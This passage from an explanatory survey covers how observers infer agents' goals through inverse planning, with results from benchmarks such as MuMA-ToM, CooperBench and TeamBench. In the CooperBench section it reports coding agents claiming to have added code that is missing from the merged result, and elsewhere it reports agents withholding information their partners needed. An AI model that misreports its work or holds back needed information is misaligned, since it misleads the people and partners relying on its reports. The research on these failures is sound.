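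In one puzzle, the person could reach the green gem without help, and opening the red door was the better way to reach the red gem. When the person asked for the blue door, this therefore suggested that they wanted the yellow or blue gem, and the team's later moves showed which one.

The researchers showed 20 such films to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instructions. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97 with instructions and 0.93 without. The table shows the average probability that people and the model gave to the correct gem.

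| Observer | At the start | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People without instructions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model without instructions | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

Instructions helped most at the beginning, before there were any actions to interpret. By the end, the actions alone had revealed nearly as much.

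Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extended the method to an assistant that acts on its inferences. Their system, CLIPS, assumes the person has a joint plan in mind and mentions only part of it. If the person puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", CLIPS can infer that they want three of each. If it is still unsure of the goal, it chooses the action with the lowest expected effort across all the possibilities. When someone asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both of the gems they might want.

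The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles and 25 household tasks. Plan length is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means the plan was 26% longer.

| Evidence the assistant used | Gem puzzles: probability of correct goal | Gem puzzles: plan length | Household tasks: probability of correct goal | Household tasks: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and instructions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
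| Instructions only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

On the gem puzzles, people who saw the same evidence gave the correct goal an average probability of 0.67. The researchers wrote the instructions, and a simulated person followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, so these tests don't show how well CLIPS would work with someone who planned poorly.

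Later work has tried this with real partners. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot built a structure from coloured blocks. Each had a picture of how it should look from their own side and couldn't see the other's picture. The robot used a language model to predict what the person would do for each picture they might have, compared the predictions with what the person did, and talked with the person as they worked.

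Five people each worked with three versions of the robot. They finished in an average of 5.2 steps when the robot inferred their goal, and 6.4 when it could talk but kept no estimate of their goal. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. The third version couldn't talk and had learned by practising with another artificial agent. In simulation, two such agents completed the task every time, in an average of five steps. But only one of the five people completed it with this robot, and the other four gave up in frustration. The robot's success with a familiar partner poorly predicted how well it would work with someone new.

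### When talk repairs poor coordination

Talking helps most when partners want the same outcome and lack only a piece of information. If A and B want to meet and A says "I'll go left", B can go left too. Neither could gain by misleading the other, so B has good reason to believe A. The two drivers who each misjudged which lane the other wanted could also have cleared up the mistake by telling each other which lane they wanted.

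In a social dilemma, talk is less reliable because a competitor has a reason to promise cooperation. If 90% of cooperators and 90% of competitors would make the promise, hearing it shouldn't change an observer's belief. If only 60% of competitors would make it, an observer who thought the speaker was 50% likely to cooperate should raise that to just 60%. Talk also doesn't help much if the speaker can't carry out the plan, or announces it and then does something else, as some AI coding agents do.

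Inverse planning can also give instructions too much weight. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats speakers as too rational by assuming that every instruction comes from the best plan. Real speakers may describe a worse plan or forget something important. CLIPS can handle some omissions, such as when a person asks for one key but needs two, because it is designed for instructions that mention only part of the plan. A misunderstanding behind the plan is harder to detect because it affects the person's words and actions in the same way.

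In an invented example, a person wants either a red gem or a yellow one, and the yellow gem is behind a blue door. Someone who wants yellow walks to the blue door 90% of the time and asks for the blue key 90% of the time. Someone who wants red does each 10% of the time, unless they mistakenly think that the red gem is behind the blue door. In that case they act and talk exactly like someone who wants yellow. The table compares an observer who ignores the possibility of this mistake with one who thinks that 20% of people who want red make it. Both observers start out thinking that the person is equally likely to want either gem.

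| Evidence | Belief in yellow, ignoring the mistake | Belief in yellow, allowing for the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks to the blue door | 90% | 78% |
| The person also asks for the blue key | 99% | 83% |

The first observer treats the request as strong confirmation. The second learns less from it, because a confused person who walked to the blue door would also ask for the blue key. More requests like it would not help tell the two explanations apart.

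Asking "Which gem do you want?" would tell them apart, because the confused person would say red. Asking about the goal can reveal a mistake that would be repeated in an instruction about the plan. Mangalindan and colleagues' robot can ask for clarification, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave questions to future work. Ghose and colleagues warn that frequent questions are a burden, and that a short answer such as "oatmeal" leaves out many details. An assistant could therefore ask about the goal first, then learn the details by watching.

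## Language models as observers and as agents being observed

Before an observer can use inverse planning, someone has to list the possible goals, describe the situation and build a planner that can act in it. That is manageable for a maze, but nobody can list in advance everything a person might want in a kitchen. Given an ordinary description or a film, language models can supply much of what inverse planning requires. They also act as agents, so people now have to infer the models' goals, including when several models work together badly.

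### How a language model fills in the calculation

Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MuMA-ToM*, built an observer called LIMP that combines language models with inverse planning. It receives a film of two people in a home, some accompanying text, and a multiple-choice question about what one of them wants or believes. It then works through five steps:

1. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, lists what the people in the film do and say. A language model does the same for the text.
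2. The language model fills in gaps. If the film doesn't show clearly what someone took from the fridge, but they had just asked where the juice was, it infers that they took the juice.
3. It turns each possible answer into a hypothesis with three parts: what the person believes about where things are, whether they want to help, hinder or do neither, and what they think the other person wants.
4. For each hypothesis, it estimates how probable each of the person's actions and remarks would be, given everything that had happened so far.
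5. It multiplies these probabilities and picks the answer with the highest result.

P(hypothesis | events) ∝ P(hypothesis) × Π P(action | earlier events, hypothesis) × Π P(remark | earlier events, hypothesis)

This is Bayes' rule as before, but without action values or a softmax rule. The language model's predictions of how people behave replace the planner. The rationality assumption remains in those predictions, but there is no β to show how many mistakes the observer allows for.

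In one example, a woman puts a potato in the fridge. When a man asks if she has seen a potato, she says she found one in the fridge, and she walks towards a table. LIMP estimates that if she were hindering him, the walk would have a probability of 0.99 and the remark 0.01. The remark is therefore strong evidence against hindering, while the walk is almost no evidence either way.

Shi and colleagues think this works because language models are better at acting out a motive than at recognising one. A model can easily write a lie for a character who wants to mislead someone, but it often fails to detect that a character is lying.

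### Questions about helping and hindering

To test LIMP, Shi and colleagues created a benchmark, also called MuMA-ToM, with 225 interactions between two simulated people. The people can see only part of their surroundings and don't start out knowing each other's goals. There are 900 questions, 300 of each of these types:

- **Belief.** John asks Mary where the beer is and finds it on the coffee table, where she sent him. If Mary was trying to hinder him, where did she least believe the beer was? The answer is the coffee table, because she helped him by accident.
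- **Social goal.** Jessica sends Kevin to a cabinet to find a magazine that isn't there. If she knew what was in the cabinet, was she helping him, hindering him or indifferent? She was hindering him.
- **Belief about a goal.** David puts a book on a desk, and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. The best of the three answers is that she thought he wanted it on the coffee table and was trying to help.

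Eighteen people answered a sample of 90 questions and were right 93.5% of the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 50.6% of the time when asked directly. LIMP used GPT-4o to estimate its probabilities and scored 76.6%, which fell to 55.3% without the inverse planning step.

### Choosing what to model

LIMP always considers the same three parts of a person's mind. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, let the language model choose which parts to consider. AutoToM starts with a simple model of the person, such as a goal and a belief. The language model suggests a few possible values for each part, discards the unlikely ones and estimates the probabilities that connect them. AutoToM then scores the whole model:

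Score = −(uncertainty about the answer) − α × (number of hidden variables)

The uncertainty is the entropy of the answer's probabilities, which is zero when one answer has probability 1. AutoToM adds a variable if that raises the score, and includes earlier time steps if the score is still too low. Because α is positive, the simpler of two models scores higher when both leave the same uncertainty.

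This rule favors confident inferences, which can still be wrong. In the earlier blue-key example, allowing for a misunderstanding made the observer less sure which gem the person wanted. Including that possibility would also make the model more complicated, so AutoToM's rule would leave it out unless the language model had included it from the start.

### Keeping track of who saw what

Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, suspected that language models often fail these tests because they lose track of events. In their system, PDDL-Mind, a language model translates the story into a starting state and a list of simple actions, such as moving, opening and telling. An ordinary program then carries out the actions one by one, rejecting any that are impossible and recording where everything is and what each person has seen and heard. The language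 model answers the question using this record, without calculating how likely the actions were under each hypothesis.

The table compares scores on MuMA-ToM. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Observer | Belief | Social goal | Belief about a goal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 67.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| LIMP | 93.4% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 76.6% |
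| AutoToM | – | – | – | 81.4% |
| PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o | 88.7% | 92.0% | 83.3% | 88.8% |
| PDDL-Mind with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 88.6% |

Without the program's checked record, PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o scored 79.6%. Yi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like this mainly test whether a model can parse a story and keep track of it. An experiment by Shi and colleagues casts some doubt on this, because GPT-4o scored only 53.2% even when they gave it the correct list of actions. The way each system wrote down the events may explain some of the difference.

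A language model with a good record still has to reason about goals. In 27 of the 40 wrong answers that Yi and colleagues examined from MuMA-ToM and a single-agent benchmark, the record was correct but the reasoning was not. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees chips and leaves them. The model concluded that she was looking for chips. An observer using inverse planning would probably avoid this mistake, because someone who wanted the chips would have taken them.

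Researchers were still using MuMA-ToM to test new observers in late 2026, for example in *Who Knows What* (2026). The latest models may do better than the ones in the table, even without a special method. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.6% when asked to reason step by step.

### Whether the tests include partners who cooperate badly

MuMA-ToM includes people who try to help but fail because they are wrong about where something is or what the other person wants. According to Shi and colleagues, the models they tested directly often couldn't distinguish failed help from deliberate hindering. But the questions remove much of the difficulty by supplying the missing information. For example, if a question says that Jessica knew what was in the cabinet, the observer can rule out an honest mistake. Shi and colleagues included this information because several explanations would otherwise fit,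 and a multiple-choice test needs one clear answer.

Without the condition, the observer would have to consider how often people make honest mistakes. Suppose 80% of housemates want to help Kevin and the other 20% want to hinder him. A hinderer always sends him to the wrong place, while a helper does so only by mistake.

| Helpers who are mistaken | Belief that Jessica was helping, after Kevin finds nothing |
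|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 30% | 55% |

*UserHarness* (2026) describes a method that counts a message as evidence of helping if it leads the listener to the right place. Judging by outcome suits MuMA-ToM's questions, but outside the benchmark it could misread an honest mistake as sabotage or a failed lie as help.

MuMA-ToM also has only two agents, who help, hinder or act independently. Like the other benchmarks described here, it doesn't test whether an observer can recognise when two partners have chosen different but equally good plans, or when each is waiting for the other to give way.

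Observers that learn from data still face the problem of assuming rational action. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to infer a simulated pedestrian's preferences, beliefs and destination. They assume that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, and acknowledge that strongly irrational routes would break the connection between intentions and behaviour.

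### Coding agents working in pairs

Language models working together provide many examples of poor coordination. *CooperBench*, released in January 2026, contains 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same software. They work on separate copies and can send messages, but can't see each other's changes. A program then merges their work, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. The features are compatible but often require changes to the same parts of the code.

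The researchers tested five models. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that had to add both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced clashes between their edits but didn't make the agents significantly more successful. The agents often agreed on which lines each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. Edits clashed less often when an agent sent a plan in the first turn (29.4% of attempts) than when none did (51.5%).

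To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read the records of 50 failed attempts and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent explains where it will add its code, and the other carries on as if that code won't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promises to add a check at certain lines and later reports that it has, but the merged code doesn't contain it |
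| Communication | 26% | One agent asks which approach the other prefers and gets no answer |

The researchers suspect that training contributes to the first problem. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, but an agent that can't see its partner's work has to trust what its partner says about it.

### How an observer could misread these failures

The earlier examples suggest that an observer who assumed the agents were competent could easily misread these records, though *CooperBench* didn't test what observers would conclude from them. The observer could mistake overwriting a partner's code for rivalry, leaving a question unanswered for indifference, and reporting work that isn't there for deceit.

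Suppose an observer thinks that 5% of agents make promises they don't intend to keep, and that those agents never do the work. The observer then finds that some promised code is missing.

| How often sincere agents fail to deliver | Belief that this agent was insincere |
|---|---|
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 30% | 15% |

An observer who expects almost no mistakes becomes fairly sure that the agent was insincere, while one who knows that these agents often fail to do what they say they will still thinks it was probably sincere.

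The rules of the task also make rivalry less plausible. If the program can't merge the two agents' work, both fail, so even an agent that cared only about its own feature would have reason to avoid a clash. The single-agent results also suggest that the problem is coordination, because the same models can often do the programming when they work alone.

An observer can also be too generous, and mistake unwillingness to cooperate for inability. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), researchers told language-model agents to maximise the group's revenue in a task where the sender lost nothing by sharing information. To separate unwillingness from inability, they automated part of the task. Several widely used models then performed almost perfectly, which showed that they understood it, but when they acted for themselves they withheld information that others needed. A small bonus for sharing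 helped these models, while less competent models needed explicit instructions. The bonus worked by giving the sender a reason to share, so the withholding looks more like indifference than hostility.

A language model may also fail to act on what it has worked out about its partner. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) studied 13 models, including 11 vision-language models, in cooperative and competitive scenes. They told the models how deeply to reason about each other, much as level-k models assign each player a depth of reasoning. The vision-language models' behaviour did not reliably change to match the assigned level. An observer who inferred these models' reasoning from their actions could therefore be wrong.

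### Newer results on teamwork

The results from January no longer describe the best systems. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets teams of agents turn recurring problems into rules that the software enforces. For example, after repeated failures, a team might require a review whenever an agent changes a shared part of the code. On *CooperBench*, pairs using this system succeeded on 371 of 469 tasks (79.1%).

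Du and colleagues excluded the other 183 tasks because they were broken. If nobody could have succeeded on those, the original 25% would correspond to about 35% of the working tasks, and the single-agent score would rise in the same proportion. Broken tasks therefore probably don't explain why pairs did worse. In a smaller test where every system used the same model, pairs with Relic succeeded on 28 of 47 tasks and a single agent on 26. That difference is too small to show that pairs are better, but pairs no longer had a large disadvantage.

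Whether teamwork helps depends on the model and the task. In *TeamBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 37.8% of tasks as a team with separate roles and 35.6% alone. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate was 16.7 percentage points higher in a team, while GPT-5.4 Mini's was 4.4 points lower. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for multiple robots or other embodied agents, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

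Coding agents can also coordinate well with partners they don't know. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026) reports that they outperformed earlier methods in the cooperative games Overcooked V2 and Yokai. In the card game Hanabi, they scored lower than specialised programs when playing with copies of themselves, but higher when playing with an unfamiliar bot. The agents signalled the conventions they meant to follow, noticed when a partner departed from one, and changed their play to establish another. An observer who assumed that language models always coordinate poorly would therefore also be wrong.

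### Judging an agent by what it believes

A language model that makes a poor move may lack the skill, the motivation or the right information. Researchers measuring goal-directedness, or how far an agent's behaviour serves a particular goal, need to separate these causes. Everitt and colleagues (2025) accounted for skill by first testing what a model could do, then measuring how fully it used that ability to pursue a goal.

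In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They then trained a second network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model seemed to represent itself, the goal and the walls. The reconstructed map was rough, but it identified around 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

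This let the researchers judge each move against both the true map and the reconstructed one. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map would have been right on the reconstructed one.

| Walls | Moves that were right on the true map | Wrong moves that were right on the reconstructed map |
|---|---|---|
| Few (density 0.2) | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| Many (density 0.6) | 87.3% | 49.6% |
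| A full maze (density 1.0) | 66.6% | 37.4% |

Some of these matches must be luck. On most maps, one or two of the four directions lead towards the goal, so perhaps a quarter to a half of the wrong moves would look correct even on an unrelated map. The result is therefore much stronger for grids with few walls than for mazes. It is also unclear whether the model used the information the researchers found. Its moves didn't change when they altered its internal activity at a single layer, only when they altered every layer at once.

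Arghal and colleagues also tested the model with a key that had no use. The model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer using inverse planning might mistakenly conclude that getting the key was one of the model's goals. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The same approach could help explain failed teamwork. If researchers could reconstruct what a coding agent believed about its partner's changes, they could check whether overwriting those changes made sense given that belief. Arghal and colleagues studied only one agent at a time, which could see the whole grid, so they have not shown that the method can recover beliefs about a partner.

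### When the agent's picture of the world is unknown

Most observers can see only what an agent does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked what such an observer can predict about how an agent will act in a new situation. They generously assumed that the agent always does what it expects to work best, that the observer knows the agent's goal, and that the agent is right about the effects of its actions in familiar situations.

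Even so, its behaviour may not reveal what it will do next. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the observer has seen how patients respond to each. The system must now treat patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two models of how the disease works fit all the earlier results. The table gives the share of patients who do well under each.

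| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the other drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the other drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

A system that learned the first model would choose B for the new patients, and one that learned the second would choose A. An observer can't tell which model the system learned by watching it treat the earlier patients, because nobody saw what would have happened to those patients at a different blood pressure.

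Bellot and colleagues worked out exactly when an observer can rule out a decision by an agent after a change that fixes the value of some variable. They also proved that if the observer knows that something will change but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. Observers can make narrower predictions if they have seen the agent in more environments or know something about the new one. But if the agent's real goal might be unrelated to the one the observer assumes, they again can't predict anything.

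A new partner is a change of this kind for agents in a team. Someone who has seen an agent work with only one partner may not know what the agent believes about partners in general.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) has a more hopeful result, which is that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, its model of the world can be reconstructed from its policy to within a known error. The two results are compatible, because knowing how an agent would pursue many different goals reveals far more than watching it pursue one in a familiar setting.

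### Two mice and one piece of cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure an agent's goals objectively, partly because other agents make the problem much harder. They discuss a measure by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this measure, a mouse has the goal of reaching some cheese to the extent that assuming this goal predicts its moves. The measure treats everything around the mouse as fixed.

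Suppose two mice can each see the other's choices. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just bad at following a scent. To calculate what either should do, a researcher has to decide whether the mice are cooperating or competing, then find an equilibrium. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the result describes how well a particular model fits the mice, not a goal the mice have independently of that model.

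This objection only partly applies to the observers built by Kleiman-Weiner and Shum and their colleagues. These observers don't have to decide in advance whether agents are cooperating, because they compare both possibilities. They also limit how many levels of reasoning they consider, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves cite evidence that people rarely go beyond two or three. But they can choose only among the explanations someone has given them, so they can't infer bluffing if it isn't included.

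The objection also applies to a single mouse. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food, and its moves in the maze may not show which. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that goal measures can be useful as long as researchers are clear about their assumptions. They recommend studying how agents behave in realistic simulations, but acknowledge that people may use the agents differently in future.

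Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical that looking inside an agent can reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from each network's internal settings which task it had learned, but did no better than chance. Arghal and colleagues had more success looking for a model's beliefs about the grid, which they mostly recovered from its activity while it was working.

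If someone could similarly recover where the first mouse thought the cheese was, they could tell a bluff from a poor sense of smell. It might be easier to test the mouse alone in the maze, where it has nobody to deceive. Suppose a mouse with a good nose finds the cheese in 90% of solo trials and one with a poor nose in 50%. An observer who began with even odds and saw the mouse succeed five times in a row would be 95% sure that its nose was good. If the mouse then moved away from the cheese when another mouse was present, the observer would have more reason to suspect a bluff.
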